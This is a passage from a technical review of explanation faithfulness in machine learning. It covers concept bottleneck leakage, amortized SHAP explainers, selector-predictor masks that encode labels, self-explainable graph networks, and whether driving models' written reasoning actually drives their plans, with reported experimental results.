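The last three columns show how an auditor could catch this. To edit a concept, Koh and colleagues set its score to the 95th or 5th percentile of its values in the training data, which here means 0.9 or 0.1. Confirming an income reading that was already correct changes the decision for 10% of applicants, and every change is an error.

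Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace the problem to the training objective. It requires each score to contain all the information about its concept, but doesn't require it to contain only that. For a real bottleneck, they write, the score s_j for concept c_j should satisfy

I(s_j ; x | c_j) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The condition means that once someone knows the true concept, the score reveals nothing more about the input. In the loan example, an applicant known to have a high income has a favoured postcode with probability 0.9, and the score reveals which it is. This is worth −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.47 bits. Postcode carries one bit in total, so 47% of the uncertainty about it has leaked through a number labelled "income".

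Joint training encourages leakage because the label error helps shape the concept scores. This may explain part of the gap between the two bottlenecks in the bird table, which have the same wiring and nearly the same concept accuracy. But training the concepts first does not prevent leakage. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network to output two concepts about images of handwritten digits, "is a four" and "is a five". They then froze it and trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only those two scores. They had removed every four and five from the data, so the true concepts were always "no" and should have been useless. The second network reached 69% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. A network that recognises fours gives a slightly higher score to digits that look a little like fours,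 and that resemblance gives some information about which digit it is.

In a second experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues invented a task with three independent yes-or-no concepts, where the label is "yes" if at least two are present. They gave the bottleneck only two of the three. Those two disagree half the time, and the third concept then decides the label. With only two concepts, the best possible AUC (the chance of ranking a random "yes" case above a random "no" case) is 0.875. The jointly trained bottleneck reached 0.999, and each known concept's score helped predict the missing concept.

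Kalampalikis and colleagues use this kind of surplus as a measure:

leakage = accuracy of the model − best accuracy possible from the true concepts

or zero if the difference is negative. On the clothing photos, a classifier with the eight true concepts gets 60%, while an ordinary concept bottleneck got 91.19%, a surplus of about 31 points. As Kalampalikis and colleagues replaced its scores with correct values, its accuracy fell towards 60%. The measure misses leakage whenever the true concepts would do better than the model. On the bird photos they determine the species completely, so no bottleneck can show a surplus there however much it leaks.

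Almudévar and colleagues tested for leakage directly by withholding some facts about each image from the concept list and training a separate classifier to recover them from the concept layer. On images of objects on a robot arm, where the task was to name the object's shape, the concept layer removed 28.1% of the uncertainty about a withheld position that was relevant to the task. The matching layer in an ordinary network, trained without concepts, removed 35.0%. The concept layer also removed 7.4% of the uncertainty about another position that was irrelevant to the task. Concept embedding models, which give each concept a list of numbers instead of one, leaked more than the ordinary network on these images, removing 43.2% of the uncertainty about the relevant position. On bird photos, the concept layer and the ordinary network's layer each removed 3.8% of the uncertainty about the withheld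 facts.

### What it costs to stop the leaks

The most direct remedy is to round each concept to yes or no before passing it to the label predictor. In the loan example, these "hard" concepts would turn 0.9 and 0.6 into the same value, removing the information about the postcode. An information penalty is meant to have a similar effect during training. The penalty used by Almudévar and colleagues amounts, under their assumptions, to a squared error that pulls each concept's score towards one fixed value when the concept is present and another when it is absent. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) penalises the total information that the concept layer keeps about the input.

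| Remedy | Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard concepts | Birds | 70.8% | 65.0% | Galliamov and colleagues |
| Hard concepts, with links between concepts | Clothing, 8 concepts | 91.2% | 57.7% | Kalampalikis and colleagues |
| Strong information penalty | Robot arm | 99.9% | 24.9% | Almudévar and colleagues |
| Strong information penalty | Birds | 77.6% | 73.5% | Almudévar and colleagues |
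| Weak information penalty | Birds | 77.6% | 78.3% | Almudévar and colleagues |
| Penalty on total information | Birds | 70.8% | 72.7% | Galliamov and colleagues |

The bird figures come from different networks and training recipes, so only the comparisons within a row mean much.

The two huge losses are less alarming than they look. On the robot images, models with hard concepts also scored about 24%, which suggests that the listed concepts contain little information about an object's shape. About 75 points of the original 99.9% therefore came from information outside those concepts. Almudévar and colleagues argue that the loss is no cause for regret, since the model was never reasoning from its concepts. A hospital choosing between the two models may still regret the loss, and would do better to look for the missing concepts.

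The accuracy gain that Galliamov and colleagues report is harder to interpret. On animal photos, their penalty barely changed the same model's accuracy (87.6% before, and 87.8% or 87.4% after, depending on the version). Removing unneeded detail can help a network generalise, and the weak penalty of Almudévar and colleagues also raised accuracy on birds. But the objective that Galliamov and colleagues start from also rewards the concept layer for being informative about the label, and leaked label information counts towards that reward. The rise in accuracy alone therefore doesn't show that the bottleneck got tighter. The relevant evidence is the reduced leakage and better responses to corrections that they also report.

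Hard concepts can also leak information. Mahinpei and colleagues found that a modest number of random, meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured a surprising amount of information about images of digits. Each concept indicates only which side of some boundary an image lies on, but a few dozen boundaries together can locate the image quite well.

Kalampalikis and colleagues had most success on the clothing photos by restricting which concepts can influence which label. If the score for "T-shirt" may depend only on "tops", the network can't use small differences in the "shoes" score to identify a T-shirt. With these restrictions and no side channel, accuracy was about 57%, below the 60% ceiling, and the measured leakage was zero. On the bird photos, the same design scored 71.13%, compared with 73.76% for the ordinary bottleneck. The design requires someone to know in advance which concepts each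 label should depend on.

### Correct and incorrect edits

If a label depends on the concepts, correcting them should raise accuracy and corrupting them should lower it. In *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, Huang, Lai and Yue (2026) tested both on photos of birds, animals and celebrities. They compared an ordinary bottleneck, a concept embedding model and a bottleneck with an extra penalty that encourages the network's internal feature detectors to form separate groups. On birds, the concept embedding model gained the least accuracy from correct values. It also lost less accuracy than the model with the extra penalty when every concept was wrong. The other two datasets showed similar patterns. An embedding can carry more information besides the concept, so one would expect both changes to affect its accuracy less.

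Each curve comes from a single training run, and Huang and colleagues describe the result as responsiveness, not as a direct measure of leakage. The extra penalty didn't reduce accuracy in that run. On birds, the model scored 68.7%, compared with 65.3% for the ordinary bottleneck.

They also edited an input by covering the parts of a hummingbird that several concepts describe. Some of the concept scores went up, and two of the four shown became wrong, but the bottleneck still predicted the right species.

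Skirzyński and colleagues built a benchmark that makes such failures easier to explain. A model must sort drawings of fictional robots into two types, "Glorps" and "Drents", using body parts such as feet and knees. Because the researchers wrote the rule that determines the type, they know which concepts matter. An ordinary network gets 88% accuracy. A concept bottleneck given the right seven concepts got 84.5%, and correcting the concepts it was uncertain about raised this to 92.0%, as the design intends.

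The results were very different when an image-and-text model, CLIP, had supplied the concept labels for training:

| Model | No edits | Up to 1 concept corrected | Up to 3 corrected | All uncertain concepts corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck | 71.9% | 60.8% | 57.3% | 53.6% |
| Concept embedding model | 84.8% | 84.8% | 84.7% | 84.8% |

Correcting the concepts lowered the bottleneck's accuracy by 14.7 points on average across the three levels of editing. To find out why, Skirzyński and colleagues "corrected" each model with its own answers, replacing a score such as 0.7 with a plain "yes". The yes-or-no answers stayed the same, yet accuracy fell by a similar amount. The models had been relying on the exact scores, as in the loan example, and any edit erased them. This test is easy to run and needs no expert, so there is little reason to skip it.

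The embedding model's concepts have some effect on its label, although the second row could suggest that it ignores them. Across the three concept sets from automated tools, correct edits lowered its accuracy by an average of at most 0.2 points, but the editing procedure changed something on only about 5% of the robots. A fall of 0.2 points overall would be about 4 points among the edited robots, which is small but not negligible. With concepts that people would have listed themselves, one correction raised the same design's accuracy from 85.8% to 88.0%.

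Another experiment on the robots shows how a concept that the classifier uses can become a parallel one. The network could barely detect whether a robot had knees, although knees mattered to the true rule. Skirzyński and colleagues barred the model from counting knees as evidence against a type, a constraint that a sensible practitioner might have chosen. Training then set the weight on knees to zero, so the concept stayed on the list but editing it no longer affected the prediction. Before any corrections, the constrained model was more accurate than the original because it had stopped using a faulty detector, so anyone choosing on accuracy alone would have picked it. But when an expert could supply the right values, it gained only 1 or 2 points, while the original gained about 8.

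The gain from corrections also depends on who makes them. A language model and a simulated human expert each answered about 80% of the concept questions correctly. The expert's answers recovered 42% of the gain that perfect corrections would have given, but the language model's recovered only 11%, because its mistakes were concentrated on knees, the concept that most often needed correcting.

### When leakage is benign

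Concept lists are nearly always incomplete, so a rule against all leakage is a rule against accuracy on many tasks. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, examine a defence of leakage that Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga put forward the same year. On this view, extra information is benign if the model stays accurate and correcting its concepts still helps. The defence proposes two conditions. Here C stands for the true concepts, Ĉ for the model's scores and Z for the side channel, which these models keep separate from the scores:

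sufficiency: I(Y ; Z | C) ≈ I(Y ; X | C)
localisation: I(Y ; Cᵢ | other C) ≈ I(Y ; Ĉᵢ | Z, other Ĉ)

Sufficiency means that the side channel carries all the information the input contains about the label Y beyond what the concepts provide. Localisation means that each concept score contributes as much unique information as the true concept, so that the side channel doesn't duplicate it.

Verghese and colleagues prove that these conditions aren't enough. A correction can do any amount of damage even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes. Suppose a lender decides purely on income, which its network reads from a payslip. One payslip in ten is blurred, equally often for high and low incomes, and on those the network always reads high income as low and low income as high. The side channel indicates whether the payslip is blurred, and the decision head has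 learned to reverse the income reading when it is, so every decision is right. If a loan officer then corrects the reading on a blurred payslip, the decision head reverses the corrected value and the decision becomes wrong.

Both conditions hold exactly in this example. Income determines the decision, so the side channel adds no further information about it. Once the blur is known, the income score determines the decision just as true income would. The problem arises because the decision head has adapted to the detector's mistakes, and neither condition covers that adaptation.

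People will rarely check every concept, so Verghese and colleagues focused on what happens partway through a series of corrections. They drew 80 different sets of 50 concepts for the bird photos, trained models with side channels on each set, and corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. One known remedy is to train the model to do well when all its concepts are correct. Correcting every concept then reduced the error on average, but 91.2% of the orders still passed through a point where the model did worse than with no corrections.

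They then added a penalty for every single correction that makes things worse:

L_mono = average of max(0, loss after one more correction − loss before it)

The share of harmful orders fell but was still 51.4%. However, an order counts as harmful even if the damage is slight, and the average worst damage fell from 0.0054 to 0.0004 in units of the task loss. Accuracy hardly changed. It was 77.94% with neither remedy, 78.21% with the first and 78.11% with both.

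On this evidence, some leakage is close to benign, in that experts can correct such a model without much risk and without losing accuracy. Harm was more common when the 50 concepts left more about the species unexplained, so a better list of concepts also helps. The list is still not a full account of the decision, which depends partly on unnamed features. The remedies also made the concept scores slightly less accurate, with a mean squared error of 0.141 with neither remedy, 0.156 with the first and 0.146 with both.

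## Masks and attribution maps produced by a trained branch

Many explanations of image classifiers highlight regions of the image. An attribution map gives each part of the input a number for how much it contributed to the output, while a mask selects some parts and leaves out the rest. Two different designs produce explanations that look much the same to users. In one, a branch outputs a map beside the label, and overwriting the map would not change the label. In the other, a selector network chooses a mask, and a predictor network computes the label from only the parts that the mask reveals.

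### A label and a map from one transformer

Yoshikawa and colleagues built the parallel design into CLIP's image network, a vision transformer. It cuts a photo into 49 square patches and represents each one by a list of numbers called a token. An extra token, the class token, collects information about the whole photo. Layer after layer, the network mixes information between all 50 tokens, and then a single matrix W computes both outputs:

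label scores = Wᵀu₀
attributions of patch m = Wᵀuₘ

Here u₀ is the final class token and uₘ is the final token of patch m. W has one column per class, taken from CLIP's representation of the class name and kept fixed during training. The label depends only on u₀, so the map is a parallel explanation.

Sharing W does not tie the map to the decision, because W multiplies different tokens in the two equations and nothing forces the attributions to add up to the label score. Yoshikawa and colleagues compared this design with one that has two separate, trainable matrices. Averaged over ten datasets, accuracy was 90.9% with the shared matrix and 90.1% with separate ones. The shared version's patch rankings also agreed slightly more with those of the target maps (a rank correlation of 0.242 against 0.211, where 1 is perfect agreement). They point out that two identical matrices, if kept frozen,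 would give exactly the same results as one. The advantage therefore comes from freezing the matrix and is no evidence that sharing it makes the map more faithful.

They also found a way to enable other classifiers to produce maps without further training. They trained two models on a large photo collection, one with the explanation loss and one without, and subtracted the second model's weights from the first's. They then added 0.7 times the difference to the weights of another classifier, such as one for traffic signs. Average accuracy across ten such classifiers fell slightly, from 89.0% to 88.6%.

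### Imitating a slow explainer

The target maps came from SHAP, a method that runs a finished classifier repeatedly with different parts of the input hidden. For feature i out of d features, SHAP averages how much revealing i changes the output h:

φᵢ = (1/d) Σ [h(S and i) − h(S)] / C(d − 1, |S|)

The sum runs over every set S of the other features, and C(d − 1, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. In the original loan model, a feature can be hidden by setting it to 0. For an applicant with high income and a favoured postcode, revealing income adds 0.2 to the score whether or not postcode is visible, so φ is 0.2 for income and 0.8 for postcode. If h is the decision instead of the score, φ is 0 for income and 1 for postcode.

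An exact calculation for 49 patches would take 2⁴⁹ (more than 500 trillion) runs of the classifier. Yoshikawa and colleagues used an approximation with 500 runs, which took about 257 milliseconds per image. Their trained network produces a label and a map in about 0.39 milliseconds.

Networks that learn to predict a slow explainer's output are called amortized explainers, because developers pay the high cost once and spread it over all later explanations. Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon (2024), in *Selective Explanations*, describe the usual training objective, which minimises the squared difference between the network's output g(x, y) and a noisy SHAP estimate φ̂. The best possible output is then the average estimate for that input and label:

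g\*(x, y) = E[φ̂ | x, y]

If the sampling errors average to zero, the network can be more accurate than the individual maps it learned from. This seems to have happened with the vision transformer. Two independent 500-run SHAP maps of the same classifier had an overlap of only 0.211 in their ten most important patches (the patches in both top tens divided by the patches in either), compared with about 0.12 by chance. The trained network's maps had an overlap of 0.279 with the same reference.

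An amortized explainer can also miss what the slow one finds. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show a restaurant review that a language model had classed as negative. The slow explainer highlighted "not amazing", but the amortized one highlighted "Better than" instead. To find such cases, they trained several explainers from different random starting points and measured how much their maps disagreed. Where an amortized map looks unreliable, their method blends in a slower estimate. For this review, blending cut the squared error from 0.31 to 0.07. The error is measured against the slow explainer's map, so the method can't detect cases where the slow explainer is itself wrong about the model.

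The formula also shows that the map describes the model SHAP was run on, which for Yoshikawa and colleagues was a separate classifier. To examine whether the map also fits the network that produces it, they looked inside that network and hid patches.

### What overlapping attention heads show

The internal comparison concerns attention heads, small units within each layer that move information between tokens. They are unrelated to the output heads discussed so far. Yoshikawa and colleagues estimated how much switching off each attention head would change the classification loss and the explanation loss, then correlated the two sets of estimates. A correlation near 1 means that the attention heads that matter most for the label also matter most for the map.

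| | Smaller model (144 attention heads) | Larger model (384 attention heads) |
|---|---|---|
| All layers | 0.49 | 0.90 |
| Early layers | 0.90 to 0.98 | Above 0.97 |
| Last layer | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| All layers, without explanation training | 0.54 | 0.90 |

The label and the map evidently share much of their computation, especially early on. Some of the gap between the models may come from their target maps. Grad-CAM produced the larger model's target maps using the classifier's gradients, so those maps are already connected to classification.

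The bottom row shows why overlap is poor evidence of faithfulness. Models not trained on explanations had just as much overlap, but their maps were misleading. In the smaller model, their patch rankings had a correlation of about −0.15 with SHAP's, so they tended to rank important patches low. Explanation training corrected this without detectably changing the overlap.

The ability to explain also comes mostly from the layers where the overlap is low. When Yoshikawa and colleagues added only the weight difference from the last six layers, they got 84% of the improvement in rank correlation. Adding only the difference from the first six layers gave no improvement.

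And the measure covers only how strongly each output depends on an attention head, not which information the output takes from that head. Suppose a single unit in the loan model carried both income and postcode, and the decision used postcode while the explanation reported income. Both would depend completely on that unit, despite using different information from it.

### Hiding the highlighted patches

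The tests that hide patches are better evidence. Yoshikawa and colleagues removed patches in order of importance and measured the effect on the predicted class's probability with four scores related to comprehensiveness and sufficiency. On traffic signs, hiding the patches the map ranked highest lowered the probability by 0.893 on average, compared with 0.798 for SHAP's choice of patches and 0.287 for random ones. Over ten datasets and four scores, the network's own maps beat random maps in all 40 comparisons and matched or beat a 500-run SHAP analysis of the same network in 36.

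These results make it likely that the highlighted patches matter to the network, at least when it is right, since the tests covered only correctly classified images. Training also used only the attributions for the true class. When the network makes a mistake, the map for its wrong answer is therefore one it wasn't trained to produce and that nobody tested, though an auditor would probably care most about those cases.

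The scores are also bad at distinguishing one model's reasons from another's. Yoshikawa and colleagues included SHAP maps of the original classifier, as it was before they added the weight difference. On four of the ten datasets, those maps beat those of the modified network on all four scores, even though the scores measured the modified network's behaviour. The two models are similar and SHAP is noisy, but a map that just finds the object in the photo will score well for any competent classifier.

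A control experiment suggests that much of the agreement with SHAP is of this general kind. Yoshikawa and colleagues shuffled the target maps, pairing each photo with another photo's map, and repeated the training. By the formula above, such a network can do no better than ignore the photo's content and output an average map. The resulting weight difference still gave 96% of the improvement in rank correlation, but only 57% of the improvement in finding the single most important patch.

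Composite images, each with a handwritten digit and an item of clothing, provide the best evidence that the maps follow the decision. One classifier identified the digit and another the clothing, and both received the same weight difference.

| | Top patches on the digit | Top patches on the clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier | 56.8% | 42.5% |
| Clothing classifier | 8.3% | 91.6% |
| Chance | 15.2% | 22.2% |

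The images are the same, so an average map couldn't produce this difference. But 42.5% of the top patches in the digit classifier's maps fall on the clothing, nearly twice the chance rate, even though the clothing isn't needed to identify the digit.

A map can also pass these tests without coming from the classifier's own network. Yoshikawa and colleagues trained a copy on the explanation loss alone, and it could barely classify, with accuracies between 0.3% and 11%. Its maps still beat random maps in 38 of 40 comparisons when used to explain the ordinary classifiers.

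### A mask that controls what the predictor sees

Putting a selector in front of the predictor seems to solve the problem, because parts that the selector doesn't highlight cannot contribute to the prediction. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021) calls this advantage "certification of exclusion".

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, showed that this guarantee covers much less than it appears to. They studied methods such as L2X and INVASE, which train the selector and predictor together to maximise

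E[log q(y | x masked by s) − λ · R(s)]

Here s is the mask, q is the probability the predictor gives to the correct label, and R(s) grows with the number of features revealed. The objective rewards accurate predictions from small masks. It doesn't require the predictor to use the values of the revealed features, and the choice of features can itself encode information.

Suppose the images show the ten digits, each image has 784 pixels, and the top row is black in all of them. The selector sees the whole image, works out the digit, and reveals one pixel from the top row:

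| Digit in the image | Pixel revealed | Colour of that pixel | Predictor's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1st in the row | Black | 0 |
| 1 | 2nd in the row | Black | 1 |
| 2 | 3rd in the row | Black | 2 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 9 | 10th in the row | Black | 9 |

The predictor is always right, but only because it has learned which digit each pixel position stands for. With a penalty of 0.01 per revealed pixel, this one-pixel code scores ln 1 − 0.01 = −0.01. A mask that reveals 60 pixels along the pen stroke, from which the predictor gives the correct digit a probability of 0.98, scores ln 0.98 − 0.60 = −0.62, so training favours the code.

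The proof by Jethani and colleagues generalises this. An input with D features has D masks that reveal exactly one feature, so the choice of mask can encode any of K classes if K is no larger than D. If the input fully determines the label, the best solution reveals at most one feature. If it doesn't, the selector can also encode probabilities, and in great detail, since there are 306,936 ways to reveal two pixels out of 784.

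In this example the explanation does affect the answer, and an editing test would confirm it, because revealing the fourth pixel instead of the third changes the answer from 2 to 3. But a user who sees a highlighted pixel will assume that its content mattered, even though repainting it white would change nothing. The selector made the real decision, using the whole image. The guarantee that hidden pixels had no influence therefore holds for the predictor but not for the whole system. Leaky concept scores mislead in much the same way.

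Real results can be nearly as extreme as this example. When Jethani and colleagues allowed L2X to reveal only one pixel of each handwritten digit, it classified 96.0% of the digits correctly, compared with 97.8% for a network given every pixel.

### Removing the code with random masks

To detect such codes, Jethani and colleagues proposed EVAL-X, a separate predictor trained on images in which each pixel is hidden at random with probability 1/2. Because the pattern of hidden pixels is unrelated to the digit, EVAL-X can learn only from the values of the visible pixels. Given the masks from the ten-digit example, EVAL-X could only guess, so the code's score would fall to ln 0.1 − 0.01 = −2.31, far below the honest mask's score.

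Training a new predictor on the selector's own masked images would not expose the problem, because the new predictor could learn the code too.

REAL-X builds the system around the same idea. Its predictor learns from random masks, and its selector then has to find small masks that work with that predictor. The methods compared as follows on the handwritten digits.

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
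|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

With ten digits, 11.4% is close to guessing. The pattern was similar when the task was to detect an enlarged heart on chest X-rays. L2X scored 75.0% with its own predictor and 54.0% under EVAL-X, where guessing gives about 50%. Two radiologists also ranked the four methods' masks for 50 X-rays by whether each mask showed enough to make the diagnosis. REAL-X had the best average rank, 1.08, and L2X had the worst, 3.57. The masks that radiologists found most plausible here were also the ones that did best without a code.

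The remedy has limits. EVAL-X is trained on images with about half their pixels visible, so an image with one visible pixel is unlike anything in its training, which could explain some of its failure on such images. Jethani and colleagues compared it with models trained separately for each subset of features and found similar results, but this check is feasible only when there are few features. The REAL-X selector also receives the whole input. It can use every pixel to identify a 7 and then reveal one stroke that is typical of sevens. That stroke is real evidence, but it may be a small part of what the selector used.

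A mask can also be poor without containing a code. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics* describes a selector that starts out choosing the less informative of two sentences. The predictor learns to use that sentence and does badly on the other, which it wasn't trained on. Switching sentences would raise the error, so the selector keeps choosing the same one. The mask correctly identifies the sentence behind the prediction, but the system would predict better if it had learned to use the other one.

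### Features that decide which other features matter

Explanations from joint training also tend to omit features that determine which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of troponin, a blood marker of heart damage, in patients with chest pain. If troponin is abnormal, heart imaging may be the best guide to the risk of death, and if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be better. A selector can use the troponin level to choose a scan and reveal only that scan, and the predictor can then infer the level from which scan it receives. The explanation omits troponin even though it determined which scan was selected.

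One test used artificial data in which the sign of one variable, x₁₁, determines which other variables set the label. A correct explanation should therefore always include x₁₁. Across three datasets, L2X selected it in 24% to 62% of cases and INVASE in 38% to 47%, while REAL-X always did. REAL-X also selected more irrelevant variables, which made up as much as 10.7% of its selections, compared with at most 3.1% for INVASE.

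*Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) extends the result to "switch features", where only the range that a value falls into matters, such as whether the temperature is above or below 20 °C. The selector can hide a switch feature whenever it falls in one chosen range, and the predictor can treat the blank as meaning that range. Predictions stay the same and the mask is one feature smaller in those cases, so the objective improves. The selector can always choose the most common range, and so hide the feature at least as often as that range occurs.

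Postcode is a switch feature in the loan model. Suppose the lender adds a selector and a predictor and trains them together to reproduce the model's decisions. The selector could reveal only the postcode when it is favoured and nothing otherwise, and the predictor could approve applicants whose postcode it receives and refuse the rest. Every decision would match the model's, and the average mask would contain half a feature. But every refused applicant would receive an explanation that omits their postcode, which was the reason for the refusal.

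Ellinson and colleagues found that INVASE included x₁₁ in about 51% of cases and L2X in about 58%, close to the 50% that this strategy would produce. The match may be partly luck, because their theorem shows that the strategy exists, not that training will find it. In single runs with correlated variables, INVASE's rate varied from 6% to 84%. INVASE found between 83% and 90% of the important variables, and nearly all of its misses were x₁₁. It would have found at least 99.8% if it had always included x₁₁.

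Their own remedy keeps joint training but fills each hidden feature with a random value from the data instead of a blank. In the loan model, the value replacing a hidden postcode would be a favoured postcode half the time, and the predictor would approve half of the applicants it should refuse. To avoid those errors, the selector has to reveal the postcode.

The protection is weaker when features are correlated. If income is visible, a low income beside a favoured postcode more often comes from a random replacement than from a real applicant, and a predictor that learns this can cut the errors from 25% of applicants to 7.5%. Ellinson and colleagues recognise this risk and say that replacements should ideally fit the visible features. They argue that leakage would then be impossible, but their proof assumes that the choice of what to hide is fixed, and a selector can base that choice on the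 hidden value.

The method revealed x₁₁ more than 99% of the time, even with correlations as high as 0.9. It was less reliable on real credit-card records with artificial labels, where age was the switch feature. There it found 87% to 96% of the important features, but 28% to 39% of the features it selected were irrelevant. INVASE and REAL-X found fewer of the important features and selected irrelevant ones at similar rates.

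### Self-explainable graph networks

Graph networks classify things made of connected parts, such as molecules, and "self-explainable" versions highlight the part of the graph that supposedly determined the label. Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023), in *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, tested four of them on two sets of molecules and two sets of artificial graphs. They ran each network on the highlighted part alone and measured how far its prediction moved:

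unfaithfulness = 1 − exp(−KL(p(Y | whole graph) ‖ p(Y | highlighted part)))

A score of 0 means no change. Christiansen and colleagues also scored random parts of the same size, and these scores considerably change how to interpret the results.

| Network and data | Accuracy | Unfaithfulness, highlighted part | Unfaithfulness, random part |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGNN+P, molecules entering the brain | 86% | 0.07 | 0.16 |
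| GISST, molecules entering the brain | 87% | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| ProtGNN, molecules causing mutations | 82% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| PIGNN+T, artificial graphs | 98% | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| PIGNN+P, artificial graphs | 100% | 0.50 | 0.42 |

ProtGNN's perfect score is not evidence that its explanation is good, because a random part of the molecule scores just as well. In five of the 14 combinations of network and dataset with usable results, the random part did at least as well as the explanation. The differences are often small compared with the variation between the five training runs, so these results are stronger evidence against a general guarantee than against any one network.

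The last row shows the clearest failure. Each graph in that row contains either a "house" shape or a ring of five nodes, and the shape fully determines the label. PIGNN+P was always right, but removing the part it highlighted made its prediction wrong in only 1% of cases, compared with 50% when a random part was removed.

Christiansen and colleagues suggest a reason consistent with the networks' architecture. PIGNN and ProtGNN compute their labels from scores that measure similarity to learned prototypes, which are typical examples or pieces of them. To show users a region, the network has to translate those scores back into nodes and connections, and the translation is inexact. The highlighted region is an extra output that the label doesn't depend on.

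More recent work tests these networks by running them on their own explanations. If the highlighted part contains all the relevant evidence, a network that receives only that part should highlight it again. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026) reports that existing networks often give a different mask the second time. Where people have marked the correct explanation, the changes mostly affect unimportant connections, while the important ones stay fairly stable.

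Researchers have also begun training networks to be self-consistent, which makes the test easier to pass for the wrong reason. The selector in the ten-digit example would probably fail at first, because an image with one visible black pixel contains no digit to recognise. But training for consistency could teach it to select whichever pixel it receives, and the code would then pass the test.

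## Driving and robot models that write reasoning before acting

Kim and colleagues' 2018 commentator explained each driving command after the controller had issued it. Many newer driving and robot systems write their reasoning before acting, so the text can affect the action. Whether it does depends on how the designers connected the two and on what the model learned to use.

### From camera images to a path

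Researchers call these systems vision-language-action models. Each starts from a language model that also accepts images. The model receives an instruction, such as "turn on the stove", and camera frames converted into tokens in the same format as the ones it uses for pieces of text. A driving model often also receives the car's speed, recent positions and route.

The model then writes its reasoning token by token and produces an action. For a car, the action is usually a trajectory, a list of points to reach over the next few seconds. For a robot arm, it is a short burst of movement. The arm model in *DeepThinkVLA* (Yin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) outputs ten steps at a time, with seven numbers per step: three to move the hand, three to rotate it and one for the gripper.

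The images and the car's state usually remain available while the model computes the action, so they provide a bypass around the text.

OmniDrive, a driving system from Nvidia and two universities, has a planning head that predicts the trajectory without receiving the written reasoning, so its text is a parallel explanation. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) left OmniDrive out of their experiments in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* for this reason.

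Language training can still improve the driving. In *OmniDrive*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write questions and answers about real traffic scenes, such as what would happen if the car accelerated and turned left. For one version of the system, adding these to the training data cut the average distance between the planned and recorded paths from 0.66 to 0.40 metres. Information about the car's own motion mattered far more, because without it the error was 2.34 metres.

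Other systems do connect the text to the action, in several ways:

| System | How it computes the action | Could editing the text change the action? |
|---|---|---|
| OmniDrive | A planning head that never receives the reasoning | No |
| AutoVLA | The same network writes action tokens after the text | Yes |
| Alpamayo-R1, Alpamayo-1.5 | A separate action decoder reads the language network that wrote the text | Yes |
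| ORION | A separate planner reads one internal "planning token", not the words | Yes, through that token |
| DeepThinkVLA | One pass fills in all the action numbers, with the text in view | Yes |

### Taking inputs away

In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) tested what driving models rely on by removing one ingredient at a time. They first built DriveMind, about 50,000 examples of recorded human driving in 61 kinds of situation. Each example separates the camera images, text about the car (its current motion, recent path and route), a passage of reasoning, and the path the human driver took.

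GPT-4.1 wrote the reasoning with access to the driver's future path, but it was instructed to make the text sound predictive. The passages are therefore rationalizations of a known outcome, much like the reasons that paid annotators gave for Kim and colleagues' driving videos.

Song and colleagues then trained copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model that accepts images and text, on different selections of these ingredients. The open-loop score compares the planned path with the human's, and the closed-loop score comes from a simulated car that follows the plan. Higher scores are better, and the figures are for a three-second horizon.

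| What the model had | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras, text about the car, reasoning | 92.56 | 92.38 |
| Cameras and text about the car | 92.58 | 92.60 |
| Text about the car only | 92.92 | 92.54 |
| Cameras, reasoning, current motion and route | 82.82 | 87.93 |
| Cameras, reasoning and route | 57.70 | 81.32 |
| Cameras and reasoning only | 54.56 | 79.19 |

Removing the reasoning made almost no difference, even when the cameras were removed too. Removing the text about the car lowered the open-loop score by 38 points. Song and colleagues found the same pattern in a second open model and in OmniDrive, and extra training that rewarded accurate plans did not raise the score of the model that reasons. They propose the Reasoning-Planning Decoupling Hypothesis, that the plan comes mainly from the text about the car and the reasoning is a byproduct with no causal effect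 on it.

A score of 92.92 without cameras is also evidence that a model can do well on this benchmark by extrapolating, since most cars keep doing what they were already doing over three seconds. Reasoning that helped only with unexpected events would barely change these averages. Cameras barely change them either, even though they clearly matter for driving.

Manalu and colleagues point out a more basic limit, which is that retraining a model without reasoning does not test whether a fixed model uses the reasoning it writes. Suppose one lender's model writes "favoured postcode" or "unfavoured postcode" and decides from that phrase alone, while a second model decides directly from the postcode. Their decisions are identical, so comparing their accuracy would suggest that the phrase is useless, even though reversing it would reverse every decision the first model makes.

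Song and colleagues also tested fixed models, and the results are stronger evidence for their hypothesis. They replaced the driving decision in the model's reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene, then let the model continue to its plan. The open-loop score fell from 92.56 to 92.39 and the closed-loop score from 92.38 to 92.17. A planner that followed the wrong decisions should have lost much more, although an average score can hide changes to individual paths.

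In another test, the researchers mirrored the car's recent path, so a drift to the left became a drift to the right, and kept the images the same. The plan switched sides, but in every output they inspected, the reasoning still supported the original direction, which fitted the images. The plan and the reasoning were responding to different inputs, as in the original loan model.

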